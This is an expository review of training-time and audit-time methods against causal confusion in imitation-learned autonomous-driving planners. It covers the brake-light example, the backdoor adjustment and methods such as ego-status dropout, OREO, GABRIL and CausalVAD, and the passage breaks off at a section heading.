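# Training-time and audit-time methods for causal robustness in autonomous driving

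## How planners learn from recorded driving and mistake correlates for causes

A planner for autonomous driving is causally robust if its plan responds to what should affect driving, such as a braking car ahead, and stays stable when irrelevant things change, such as a billboard beside the road. Most planners learn by imitating recordings of expert drivers. These recordings contain the few things that prompted the expert's decisions along with everything that happened to accompany them, so a planner can come to depend on the wrong things. Training-time methods change how a planner learns so that it depends on real causes. Audit-time methods change a finished planner's inputs or internal signals to measure what its plan depends on.

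### Learning to drive by imitation

Engineers traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules: perception found the objects around the car, prediction estimated where they would go, planning chose a path and control turned the wheel. The problem with this design is that a perception module can improve its detection score without helping the planner much, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

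An end-to-end planner replaces the chain with one neural network, which engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. The path is usually a short list of waypoints, which are the positions the car should reach at half-second intervals over the next few seconds. A controller converts them into steering and acceleration. Many of these networks still have recognisable stages for detection and prediction, but they count as end-to-end under Guan and colleagues' definition because the training ties those stages to the final plan.

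The usual training method is imitation learning. A car with an expert at the wheel records, at each moment i, the sensor data xᵢ and the path yᵢ that the expert went on to drive. The network f receives xᵢ and outputs a path of its own. A loss function measures how far apart the two paths lie, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to shrink the gap. After many passes through the recordings the network comes close to minimising

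average over i of ‖ f(xᵢ) − yᵢ ‖

This recipe with nothing added is called behaviour cloning. It scales well because ordinary driving logs are plentiful.

The formula does not include the expert's reasons for acting. Suppose drivers in the recordings brake for pedestrians, and pedestrians tend to appear near shop awnings. Awnings then help predict braking, and the network can lower its loss by using them. Researchers call it causal confusion when a network learns to act on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. The trained planner's dependence on that feature is called spurious reliance, or a shortcut.

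### What the planner has to work with

One of two internal signals that come up often in this literature is the object query, the vector a planner uses to represent one detected road user or map element. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which audits finished planners, describes each query as encoding an entity together with its 3D box, velocity, class and detection confidence. VAD, a 2023 planner that several later methods build on, has separate sets of queries for objects, map elements, the motion of other road users, and the car itself. The last stage of the network combines them into a path.

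The other signal is ego status, the car's own motion data, such as speed and acceleration. (Some benchmarks also count the navigation command, left, straight or right, as part of it.) With Q for the set of queries and e for ego status, the planner's output is

plan = f(Q, e)

A planner needs ego status because a car travelling at 50 km/h will be roughly 14 metres further on in a second unless something changes. Ego status can also become a shortcut for the same reason. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing, so a network can predict much of recorded driving from the car's past motion while making little use of the cameras. Such a network fails when something in the road requires a change in that motion.

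### Two ways of grading a plan

Whether anybody notices a shortcut depends on how they test. In open-loop evaluation the planner never drives. It receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, and a program compares that path with the recording. The standard measure is L2 error, the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human drove. If the planned waypoints are p₁ to p_T and the human's positions at the same times are h₁ to h_T, then

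L2 error = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ pₜ − hₜ ‖

L2 error is cheap to compute and easy to reproduce. It also treats one driver's choice as the only right answer: a planner that gives a parked van an extra metre of room collects about a metre of error for it. And ego status alone can produce excellent scores, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*

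In closed-loop evaluation the planner drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what it sees next. If it drifts towards the kerb, its next camera image shows the road from too near the kerb, a view that careful experts seldom recorded. Open-loop evaluation instead grades the planner in situations that the expert created. Guan and colleagues give this difference as the first structural reason why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

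Three benchmarks supply most of the numbers in the work on causal robustness.

nuScenes is a set of real recordings, and the usual home of open-loop L2 figures. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, published 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from a car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser range scanner), and labelled the objects in them with 3D boxes.

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner sees real sensor data once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users follow their recorded motions. The outcome is scored between 0 and 1. The score falls to zero if the car leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with another road user, and otherwise depends on progress, time to collision and comfort, weighted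 5, 5 and 2. The benchmark also filters out easy scenes. Before this filtering, a baseline that only held its speed and heading scored 79% against a human's 91%, which shows how uneventful most recorded driving is. After filtering, the baseline scored 22% and the human 95%.

Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with a safety-critical situation, according to *iPad* (2025), a paper about one of the planners tested on it. Its success rate is the share of routes that a planner finishes in time without a violation, and its driving score combines route completion with penalties for violations. The "expert" driver that planners learn to imitate from its training data is itself a neural network.

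### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard account of causal confusion, which begins with a thought experiment about a dashboard.

Two networks with the same architecture learn to drive by behaviour cloning. Model A receives images that show the windshield and the dashboard, including an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both models reach a low training loss. On the road, model B drives well and model A does not, because model A has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause and learned to brake only when the light is on.

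Model A had all the information model B had, including the pedestrian for whom the driver was braking, plus an extra input. That input did harm because it offered an easier way to fit the recordings. In a two-second stop recorded at ten frames per second, the expert is braking in all twenty frames, and in nineteen of them the light is already on from the frame before. A network that follows the rule "brake if the light is on" gets those nineteen frames right by using one small patch of pixels that never moves. To do as well by detecting pedestrians, it would have to recognise people of all shapes in all positions. The rule fails only on the first frame, when the driver has to decide to brake.

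Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the fault. The rule predicts well there too, because an expert is still driving and the light comes on whenever the expert brakes. The rule fails when the policy (the trained network) drives the car. If a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off.

De Haan and colleagues explain this with a confounder, a factor that makes the observed scene and the expert's action correlate by influencing both. Here the confounder is the previous state of the world together with the previous action. A pedestrian in the road a tenth of a second ago made the driver brake, which turned on the brake indicator light. The pedestrian is still in the road now, so the driver keeps braking. The light and the current braking correlate because of these earlier events, but the light has no influence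 on what the driver does.

The dashboard example is hypothetical, but the same paper tested simpler versions of it in several standard control tasks and video games. The experiments added the previous action to what the learner could observe, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. In Pong, the policy with the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than the policy without it, but earned lower rewards when it played. Across the tasks, learners with the added information needed many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did.

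In an earlier driving experiment, Dequan Wang and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to compare two policies with the same architecture, only one of which had access to the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions (lower is better) | 2.94 | 1.30 |
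| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the expert's actions. The policy with history predicted those actions better but drove worse by every other measure, with nearly twice the collisions. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. Their account predicts this pattern, but the comparison does not isolate which part of the history made the driving worse, and the collision figures vary widely. To remedy the problem, they propose finding the true causes by intervening, either by letting candidate policies act or by consulting the expert.

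### Seeing and setting

An intervention, written do(X), means setting the variable X by hand while leaving the rest of the system alone. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. A reading of zero on a working gauge is good evidence that the boiler has no pressure, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure. So P(pressure | reading), the probability of a pressure given an observed reading, differs from P(pressure | do(reading)), the probability given a forced reading. Similarly, switching on the brake light by hand does not change how the expert drives.

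Training and auditing methods for planners both start from a graph with three variables. C is the context, such as road type, weather or traffic density. S is the scene as the planner perceives it, and Y is the plan.

```
          context C
          /       \
         v         v
    scene S -----> plan Y
```

Only the arrow from the scene (S) to the plan (Y) should govern driving. But C also affects both, which creates a second connection, called a backdoor path, that runs backwards from S to C and then forwards to Y. This path adds correlation between the scene and the plan that does not come from the scene's influence on the plan.

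The algebra follows from the graph. The probability of a particular combination of context, scene and plan is

P(c, s, y) = P(c) · P(s | c) · P(y | s, c)

Someone who only watches, and who picks out the cases where S happens to equal s, obtains

P(y | s) = Σ_c P(y | s, c) · P(c | s)

Now suppose that someone sets S to s by hand. The context no longer has a say in what the scene contains, so the factor P(s | c) drops out of the product, and what remains is

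P(y | do(s)) = Σ_c P(y | s, c) · P(c)

This is the backdoor adjustment. The two formulas differ only in their last factor. The observational formula weights each context by how common it is *among cases that contain the scene s*, while the adjustment weights it by how common it is overall, so the scene no longer serves as a clue to the context.

A small example with invented figures shows how much that can matter. The mailbox comes from Guo and colleagues, who plant a mailbox shortcut in an artificial planner to test their audit. The example has 1,000 recorded moments, half on residential streets and half on main roads. Residential streets have more mailboxes. Drivers also brake more often there because there are more driveways and children, but they don't brake for the mailboxes.

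| Context | Mailbox in view | Moments | Expert brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street | yes | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Residential street | no | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Main road | yes | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Main road | no | 400 | 40 (10%) |

Within either type of road, the mailbox makes no difference at all. Pool the rows, however, and the expert brakes in 210 of the 500 moments with a mailbox and in 90 of the 500 without:

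P(brake | mailbox) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42

P(brake | no mailbox) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18

A mailbox more than doubles the observed rate of braking. The adjustment replaces the weights 0.8 and 0.2 with the overall share of each type of road, which is one half:

P(brake | do(mailbox)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30

P(brake | do(no mailbox)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30

Putting up a mailbox does not change how often the expert brakes. A planner that learned the pooled rates would brake too often on a main road with a mailbox, 42% of the time compared with the expert's 10%. On a residential street without a mailbox, it would brake too rarely, 18% of the time compared with the expert's 50%, and this is the error that could hurt someone.

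If a planner could identify the type of road perfectly, the mailbox would add no useful information. Planners tend to learn shortcuts when the real cause is hard to extract from the images, or absent from them, and the correlate is easy to spot.

The calculation also worked only because the table has a column for context. Kaddour and colleagues state that, in general, one can compute the effect of an intervention from observed data if the causal graph is known and there are no hidden confounders. Otherwise, more data of the same kind may not help. Driving logs don't record everything that influenced the driver. They may also lack some of the cases the formula needs. If no main road in the recordings had a mailbox, the table's third row would be empty and the formula would be missing a value.

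In the recordings, Y is what the expert did, and nobody can go back and move the mailbox, so a training method has to estimate P(Y | do(S)) indirectly. When Y is instead the plan produced by a finished planner, it depends only on the planner's inputs, so a tester can delete the mailbox from them, run the network again and see whether the plan changes. This test needs no adjustment formula, but someone has to decide which objects should affect the plan.

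### A design principle or a measurement

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, argue for addressing the problem during training. They hold that current end-to-end planners learn correlations between scene and plan, and they doubt that adding an explanation module to such a planner would make it trustworthy. They want to change the learning objective from P(planning | scene) to P(planning | do(scene)), and they rebuild VAD on that basis. They conclude that causal reasoning should be "a core design principle, rather than a post-hoc analysis tool".

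Guo and colleagues argue that retraining is expensive and gives no way to audit a planner already on the road. They aim to take a frozen planner, one whose parameters stay unchanged during the test, and determine whether, where and how much it relies on spurious correlations. They state the same backdoor formula as Tang and colleagues and describe their work as complementary to CausalVAD.

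## Training against shortcuts with data, input masking and feedback

CausalVAD must estimate the context behind each scene before it can adjust for that context. Most training-time methods don't use such an estimate. Their designers usually identify a suspected shortcut, such as the car's past motion, and change the data, the network, the training target or the source of feedback to make that shortcut less useful to the planner.

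Shortcuts are worth addressing during training because, besides causing errors directly, they can keep a network from learning other things it needs. If a network can fit the recorded driving using past speed, it has little pressure to learn what a pedestrian looks like. An audit can detect that gap after training but can't correct it.

### Hiding the car's own motion

Past motion is the most commonly suspected shortcut. A planner has the copycat problem when it extrapolates from past motion and largely ignores the road. When the car is stopped, this is called the inertia problem. A car that was stationary a moment ago is usually still stationary, so the planner keeps it stopped after the light turns green. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) counted a simulated drive as an inertia failure if the car had almost no speed for at least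 15 seconds before time ran out.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) illustrates the problem with the example of a stop sign. Experts slow down before they reach the sign, so many training examples already show deceleration in the recent past, and the network can learn to rely on that deceleration as its cue to stop. When it drives by itself, nothing starts the deceleration, so it runs the sign. Bansal and colleagues trained their planner at Waymo on about 60 days of driving and erased the car's past positions from half of the training examples. In those examples, the network had to predict the expert's next move from the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles.

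They tested the finished planner in 20 simulated scenarios with and without a stop sign, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them. This was an early counterfactual test, but it reveals little about the effect of dropout (randomly hiding inputs), because the planner had also trained on artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. A version with dropout but none of these additions hit a parked car in about half of the trials and never recovered when it started away from the lane centre. Every version they compared had dropout, so the comparison can't show what dropout contributed.

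Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, made the missing comparison by varying the information the planner received about its own car. They used nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,300 hours of recorded driving and a closed-loop simulator. Scores run from 0 to 100, and other traffic follows its recorded motion.

| The car's own data in the input | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
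|---|---|---|
| Past motion (better of two versions) | 90.28 | 61.02 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 |
| The same plus speed, acceleration and steering | 88.55 | 83.19 |
| The same plus speed, acceleration and steering, with dropout | 87.07 | 86.48 |

Models given past motion as an input imitated recordings best but drove by far the worst. Even current measurements could act as a shortcut. In one left turn, changing only the input steering angle from 0.15 to 0.5 radians sent the planned path off the road.

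The dropout in the last row works on individual measurements. The network turns each measurement into a vector, and an attention layer combines the vectors. During training, the dropout deletes the vectors for speed, acceleration and steering, each with a probability of 0.75, but always keeps position and heading. The designer has to know which inputs are suspect and represent each one separately. That is easy here because ChauffeurNet and PlanTF, the planner by Cheng and colleagues, are not end-to-end planners and receive a structured description of the scene from a separate perception system.

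An obvious objection is that true speed is a valid cue. Bansal and colleagues' own plots show the cost of hiding it: without past motion, the network spreads its prediction of the next position along the lane. Cheng and colleagues concede that a planner with only position and heading is fundamentally ambiguous, and its open-loop score of 81.13 bears them out. Their reply is that dropout hides speed for part of the training and never on the road. The planner with dropout keeps most of the open-loop accuracy and drives slightly better than the one that never sees speed. On a set of deliberately hard scenarios the gap is wider, 72.68 against 68.44. (How much dropout adds is less certain, because they give 83.19 for the planner without it in one table and 77.28 in another.)

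This answers the objection, but dropout has a different weakness. With a single masked input and a masking probability p, training minimises

p · (error with speed hidden) + (1 − p) · (error with speed visible)

A flexible enough network can detect whether speed is missing and learn a separate rule for each case. It could use the road when speed is missing and the shortcut when speed is present, as it always is once the network drives the car. Dropout presumably helps because the two cases share most of the network's parameters, so what the network learns about the road in one carries over to the other, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

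### Altering scenes and separating signals

Training can also make the network more sensitive to a known cause, whereas masking hides a suspected correlate. In *PLUTO*, Cheng, Chen and Chen (2024) were concerned about planners that slow down because neighbouring cars are slowing, without responding to the red light. They made altered copies of training scenes, for example by removing the leading vehicle or, according to the summary in *CarPLAN* (2026), inverting the traffic light. They then trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls its internal representations of similar scenes together and pushes those of dissimilar scenes apart. The altered scene counts as dissimilar to the original, so ignoring the vehicle or the light increases the loss.

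A contrastive loss requires a list of causes, but nobody needs to know how the expert would have driven without the leading vehicle, which no recording contains. The loss acts on the representation and affects the plan only indirectly. *AlignDrive* (2026) criticizes PLUTO's alterations for this and proposes changing the distance the car should travel along its path to suit the other road users. PLUTO was the first learned planner to beat the best rule-based planner on nuPlan, but that result doesn't isolate the benefit of the altered scenes. PLUTO also reused PlanTF's dropout, and a rule-based step helped choose its final path, as *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) explains.

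End-to-end planners are a harder case because ego status doesn't remain a separate input. In VAD and similar designs, it enters the encoder that turns camera images into a bird's-eye-view feature map, which everything downstream uses. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (AAAI 2026), Tang, Feng and colleagues consider this early mixing the root cause of the shortcut. They argue that dropout and contrastive training refine the inputs but leave the route from ego status to the plan in place.

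Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. The scene-driven branch builds a bird's-eye map without ego status, detects road users and map elements in it, and uses them to form a planning decision. The ego-driven branch builds a second map with ego status, skips detection, and bases its decision largely on the car's motion. A fusion module starts from a summary of the scene-driven map, relates the two decisions through attention layers, and produces one path. The planner can therefore still use speed, which is meant to address the objection about valid cues. The designers had to know in advance that ego status was the problem, and the design does not address mailboxes or billboards.

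Separating the two branches blurred moving objects in the scene-driven map, because the network can't compensate for the car's own movement without ego status. Adding the branches alone raised the average L2 error on nuScenes from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, although the collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.15%. Tang and colleagues then trained the scene-driven map to resemble the sharper ego-driven one, which reduced the L2 error to 0.58 metres and the collision rate to 0.08%. The complete planner had an L2 error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for VAD. On turns, its error was 0.63 metres, compared with 0.91 for VAD. The result on turns is more informative because about three quarters of nuScenes is straight driving.

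To test reliance on ego status directly, they fed both planners false speeds.

| Speed given to the planner | L2 error, VAD | L2 error, AdaptiveAD | Bench2Drive driving score, VAD | Bench2Drive driving score, AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.61 | 0.47 | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Half | 3.05 | 2.41 | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| One and a half times | 3.22 | 2.74 | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| Zero | 5.54 | 4.08 | 14.63 | 19.91 |
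| 100 m/s | 14.93 | 5.06 | 6.14 | 9.42 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveAD is markedly more resilient than VAD. It performs better in every row, but it was already better with the correct speed input. With speed set to zero, L2 error grows about ninefold for both planners, and both lose close to 30 points of driving score. AdaptiveAD has a clearer advantage on NAVSIM, where it loses 25 points and VAD loses 30, and in L2 error at 100 m/s, an unrealistic speed for a road car. The test is also flawed because a planner that uses speed properly should plan a shorter path when its speed input is zero, and L2 error counts that as a failure.

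### Masking objects and following the driver's gaze

All of the methods above need someone to name a suspected shortcut or a cause. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, tried to avoid this with OREO, which hides objects of every kind at random. A first network learns to compress images into patches, each labelled with one of 512 codes, and patches that show similar things tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO selects each code with a probability of one half and hides every patch that has it. This hides a whole object at once, whereas ordinary dropout removes scattered units and usually leaves enough of the object to recognise.

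They tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, the same set-up that de Haan and colleagues had used. On a scale where 100% is human performance, plain behaviour cloning averaged 73.2%, ordinary dropout 79.0% and OREO 105.6%. OREO took six hours to train instead of three.

Because OREO has no list of objects likely to be spurious, it hides causes as readily as correlates. If it hides the only pedestrian in a scene, the target is still the expert's braking, so that example teaches the network to brake for whatever else is in view, perhaps a shop awning. Information about which objects mattered to the expert would prevent this.

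In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) get that information from the expert's gaze. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) had earlier used gaze to decide where to apply dropout, and in a driving simulator the car went 58.5% further between infractions than with uniform dropout. GABRIL instead uses gaze as an additional training target, so it needs no eye tracker after training.

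The method starts by turning gaze into a mask. An eye tracker under the monitor records where the driver looks in each frame. For frame i, the procedure places a soft spot at the current gaze point and adds fainter, wider spots for the frames before and after:

gᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N( gaze point in frame i+j , variance γ²/β^(2|j|) )

Here N is a two-dimensional bell curve, γ sets its width, and α and β are numbers below 1 that make distant frames fainter and more diffuse. Future frames count because drivers often look at things just before they become important. After rescaling the mask to run from 0 to 1, the procedure compares it with a map of where the image encoder is most active, and adds the mismatch to the usual imitation loss:

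total loss = imitation loss + λ · ‖ activity map − gaze mask ‖²

The network lowers this loss by being active where the driver looked and quiet elsewhere.

The supporting theory rests on one assumption. If s stands for the true causes and t for everything else in the scene, gaze must not depend on t:

P(gaze | do(s, t)) = P(gaze | do(s, t′))

Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts get distracted. A driver may also notice a car in peripheral vision without looking at it, and the loss then discourages the network from responding to that part of the scene.

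On 15 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 27.1% on average, OREO by 11.3%, and the two combined by 29.3%. Without the previous action on the screen, both methods improved on behaviour cloning by 13.0%. The driving experiment was much smaller, with 71 minutes of driving in CARLA on ten Bench2Drive tasks chosen because they could produce causal confusion. GABRIL raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting. That was the best result among the methods Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried, but they trained only one model per method, so part of the difference could be luck. They left out OREO because it trained too slowly. Gaze also marks places in an image, and they say they did not design GABRIL for the copycat problem.

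### Replacing the expert's path as the target

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, instead attribute the problem to the training target. They point out that a recorded path reflects driving style, time of day and small control errors as well as the road. A network trained to reproduce all of it will learn to predict the noise from something in the scene. They add three losses whose targets come largely from the planner's own perception of lanes and other road users.

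1. Lane choice. The planner picks out the current lane and its neighbours from the lane centrelines it has detected, and scores each one. The correct answer is the lane nearest the end of the expert's path.
2. Position in the lane. For each point on the expert's path, the procedure finds the nearest point on that lane's centreline. If the two are close enough, the centreline point becomes the target. Otherwise the expert's point stays.
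3. Avoiding others. The procedure draws boxes around the car and the other road users at each future moment, using their predicted paths. Where two boxes overlap, the planner pays a penalty of max(0, β − d), where d is the distance between the two and β is the distance at which the penalty stops.

This approach relies on the prior assumption that good driving means staying near the middle of a suitable lane and not hitting anything. The second loss can also remove deviations that had a good reason, such as leaving an extra half metre of room for a parked van, though the third loss restores some of that caution.

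In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the planner scored 78.08 with a success rate of 48.64%, while VAD, which has a similar architecture, scored 42.35 with a success rate of 15.00%. The planner also had the lowest comfort score in the comparison. Huang and colleagues then added the losses one at a time and measured success in two difficult kinds of scenario.

| Training | L2 error (m) | Merging | Overtaking |
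|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 | 16.46% | 13.33% |
| With centreline target | 0.78 | 24.44% | 26.25% |
| With lane choice as well | 0.75 | 23.75% | 44.44% |
| With all three losses | 0.77 | 35.00% | 73.33% |
| All three losses, no imitation loss | 2.89 | 31.25% | 35.56% |

Without the imitation loss (last row), L2 error more than triples, yet the planner succeeds about twice as often as the one that only imitates.

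It is harder to say whether the gain comes from less causal confusion, because the experiments measure driving and none of them changes an irrelevant object to see whether the plan changes. Penalising predicted collisions would probably help even a planner that uses no shortcuts. The expert in Bench2Drive is a neural network, so human driving style can't be the source of the noise there. Huang and colleagues say the main limitation is that the method depends on accurate perception. If the planner misplaces a centreline, it trains towards the wrong place.

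In *DistillDrive*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also look for a richer training target than a single recorded path. They think existing planners focus too much on ego status, so they train a planner on knowledge from another model and a more varied set of examples to imitate.

### Learning from trial driving

The methods so far never let the planner find out what happens when it acts on a shortcut. Trial driving was part of the remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed in 2019. They begin with n separate variables X that describe the scene, and a list G of n ones and zeros that records which variables count as causes. One network learns a policy for every possible list:

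policy_G(X) = f( X ⊙ G , G )

The symbol ⊙ means that the network receives only the variables with a 1 in the list. The lists are random during training, which is close to dropout. After training, de Haan and colleagues search for the list that works best, whereas a dropout policy drives with every input switched on.

The procedure can search by trial driving or by querying the expert. In trial driving, it samples a list of variables, runs the corresponding policy for one episode and records the total reward. It then fits a weight wᵢ to each variable, giving high weights to variables whose presence goes with high reward, and samples the next list with probability proportional to exp(Σ wᵢGᵢ). After enough episodes, it keeps the most probable list. With expert queries, the procedure collects the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do. Lists whose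 policies match the expert's answers score higher.

In two simple control tasks, trial runs identified the correct causes within tens of episodes. DAgger, an older method that repeatedly asks an expert to label the situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries in one task and tens of thousands in the other to reach similar rewards. In Pong and UpNDown, an Atari driving game, the search brought the policy back to the level it had reached without the misleading symbol. Dropout helped only in UpNDown. Expert queries did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to agreement with an expert being an imperfect proxy for reward.

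The search doesn't require a suspected shortcut in advance, but each variable must represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three variables of one task together, the results got worse. Camera images aren't divided into such variables, so another network has to extract them first, and de Haan and colleagues used only 30 to 50 for an Atari screen. Samsami and colleagues object that the complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the number of possible lists does double with each one added. Fitting a single weight per variable avoids trying every list, but it assumes that each variable contributes independently.

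Samsami and colleagues replaced the search with a statistical test that keeps a variable if its past helps predict the car's future speed. The test kept two of 128 variables. In CARLA, their planner had over 75% fewer inertia failures and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. The test identifies true causes only if the variables include everything that influences speed, so a hidden confounder can make it fail.

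Closed-loop reinforcement learning also uses trial driving, but without a list of causes. The policy drives in a simulator, receiving rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and training adjusts the network to increase its total reward. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is on will hit the pedestrian and lose reward, even though it fits the recordings. Huang and colleagues describe RAD, a 2025 method, as applying this idea to causal confusion. RAD trains the policy in scenes reconstructed by 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded place so that a computer can render it from new viewpoints, and uses specialised rewards to steer the policy towards real causes.

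With reinforcement learning, the designer no longer has to identify the shortcut but must supply a reward and a realistic simulator. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) say in *CarPlanner* that reinforcement-learning planners have struggled with inefficient training and large-scale real-world driving. According to *FlowDrive* (2025), CarPlanner outperforms imitation methods, and another planner, Plan-R1, first learns from expert data and then improves through rule-based rewards. *FlowDrive* adds that such methods usually need carefully designed rewards and substantial training.

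We can't tell from a higher driving score which shortcuts the policy has stopped using. Reinforcement learning should work best against correlations that depend on who is driving, such as those involving the brake light or past speed, because both change as soon as the policy takes over from the expert. Mailboxes stay in place whoever is driving, so if simulated streets have them in the same places as real ones, the policy's actions won't break the link between mailboxes and residential streets. That shortcut will disappear only if the simulator contains enough exceptions for the resulting mistakes to reduce the reward.

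## Training with backdoor adjustment: CausalVAD

Trial driving can leave the mailbox shortcut in place. The backdoor adjustment can remove it using recordings alone, but this requires knowing the context behind each scene, which driving logs usually lack. CausalVAD, which Tang and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, estimates this context by sorting VAD's internal signals into a few typical contexts. It trains the planner to subtract what those contexts contribute.

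### Three places where VAD can confuse causes

Tang and colleagues start by drawing VAD as a causal graph, where an arrow means that one internal signal feeds into the next. Agent queries represent the motion of other road users, and the ego query represents the car itself.

```
camera images                 ->  bird's-eye map
bird's-eye map                ->  object queries, map queries
object queries + map queries  ->  agent queries
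agent queries + map queries   ->  ego query  ->  plan
```

CausalVAD identifies a source of confounding at each stage. In perception, the source is objects that often appear together. Pedestrians often appear with strollers, for example, so the network can label an unclear shape a pedestrian because a stroller is next to it. Traffic lights and crosswalks also tend to appear together, which causes the same problem in mapping.

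In prediction, the object and map queries come from the same bird's-eye map, so they are correlated. This makes it hard for the network to learn whether a car is responding to surrounding traffic or to its lane. In nuScenes, cars in straight lanes nearly always go straight, so a network can predict well from the lane alone.

In planning, the agent and map queries reach the ego query together. Suppose the other cars in the recordings brake mostly at intersections. The expert slows down because of those cars, but the intersection predicts this almost as well, so the planner may learn to slow down for intersections. It would then brake at an empty intersection and react slowly to a car that brakes anywhere else.

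### Building a dictionary of contexts

The contexts are unlabelled, so Tang and colleagues extract them from a trained VAD planner. They run it once over the whole training set and save its object, map and agent queries. A clustering algorithm then groups similar queries within each type. The centre of each group becomes a prototype, a vector meant to represent one typical context.

The resulting dictionary has 10 object prototypes and 3 map prototypes because nuScenes has 10 object categories and 3 map element categories (lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries). It has 6 agent prototypes because motion predictors typically output 6 possible paths for each road user.

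The match between 10 clusters and 10 categories is a little worrying. The algorithm groups vectors by similarity alone, so one cluster may contain the cars and another the pedestrians. Each cluster's centre would then represent a kind of object rather than the circumstances in which it appears. Tang and colleagues describe the method as an approximation of backdoor adjustment and do not claim to prove that it identifies true causal effects.

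In the second stage, Tang and colleagues insert the dictionary into a new network and train the network from scratch, so that it doesn't first learn the spurious correlations and then have to unlearn them. They keep the dictionary frozen throughout. They argue that training could otherwise shrink the prototypes towards zero and make the subtraction meaningless.

Freezing creates a different difficulty. The prototypes come from the old network's queries, and there is no obvious reason why a network trained from scratch would encode a straight lane with the same numbers. Tang and colleagues argue that the relations between queries should be similar in both networks because both learn from the same labels. That is plausible, but the modules compare coordinates directly, and similar relations don't guarantee similar coordinates. The new network may instead learn to align its queries with the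 dictionary.

### From averaging to subtracting

The backdoor adjustment averages predictions over contexts, whereas CausalVAD subtracts something from them. Two assumptions connect these operations. The first is that a score inside the network is the sum of a causal part a, which depends on the scene s, and a context part b, which depends on the context c:

score(s, c) ≈ a(s) + b(c)

The second is that the average can move inside the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities:

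Σ_c P(c) · softmax( a(s) + b(c) ) ≈ softmax( a(s) + Σ_c P(c) · b(c) )

The left side is the backdoor adjustment, and the right side takes much less computation. The approximation can be rough. Suppose a class leads the only other class by 0 points in one context and 4 points in another, and the two contexts are equally common. The average of the two probabilities is 0.74, but the probability at the average lead of 2 points is 0.88.

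Tang and colleagues cite *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (2020) for this approximation. That method learns features of objects in photographs. In its standard example, toilets and sinks appear together so often that a network predicting what is near a toilet ends up relying on the sink. The remedy also uses a fixed dictionary, with one averaged vector for each category of object, but it *adds* the average context to each prediction.

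CausalVAD subtracts because, on Tang and colleagues' account, a network trained on biased data outputs the causal and context parts mixed together. Removing an estimate of the context part should leave the causal part. Their written derivation has a gap, though. It gives the biased network's output and the adjusted output the same expression, which would leave nothing to correct. The mailbox example suggests a repair, because a network fitted to recordings weights each context by P(c | s) and not by P(c):

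biased score ≈ a(s) + Σ_c P(c | s) · b(c)

Subtracting the sum leaves a(s). The adjusted score also contains Σ_c P(c) · b(c), but that term is the same for every scene, so a classifier can learn it as a constant. This reading fits the modules well because they weight the prototypes by their similarity to the current query.

### The perception module

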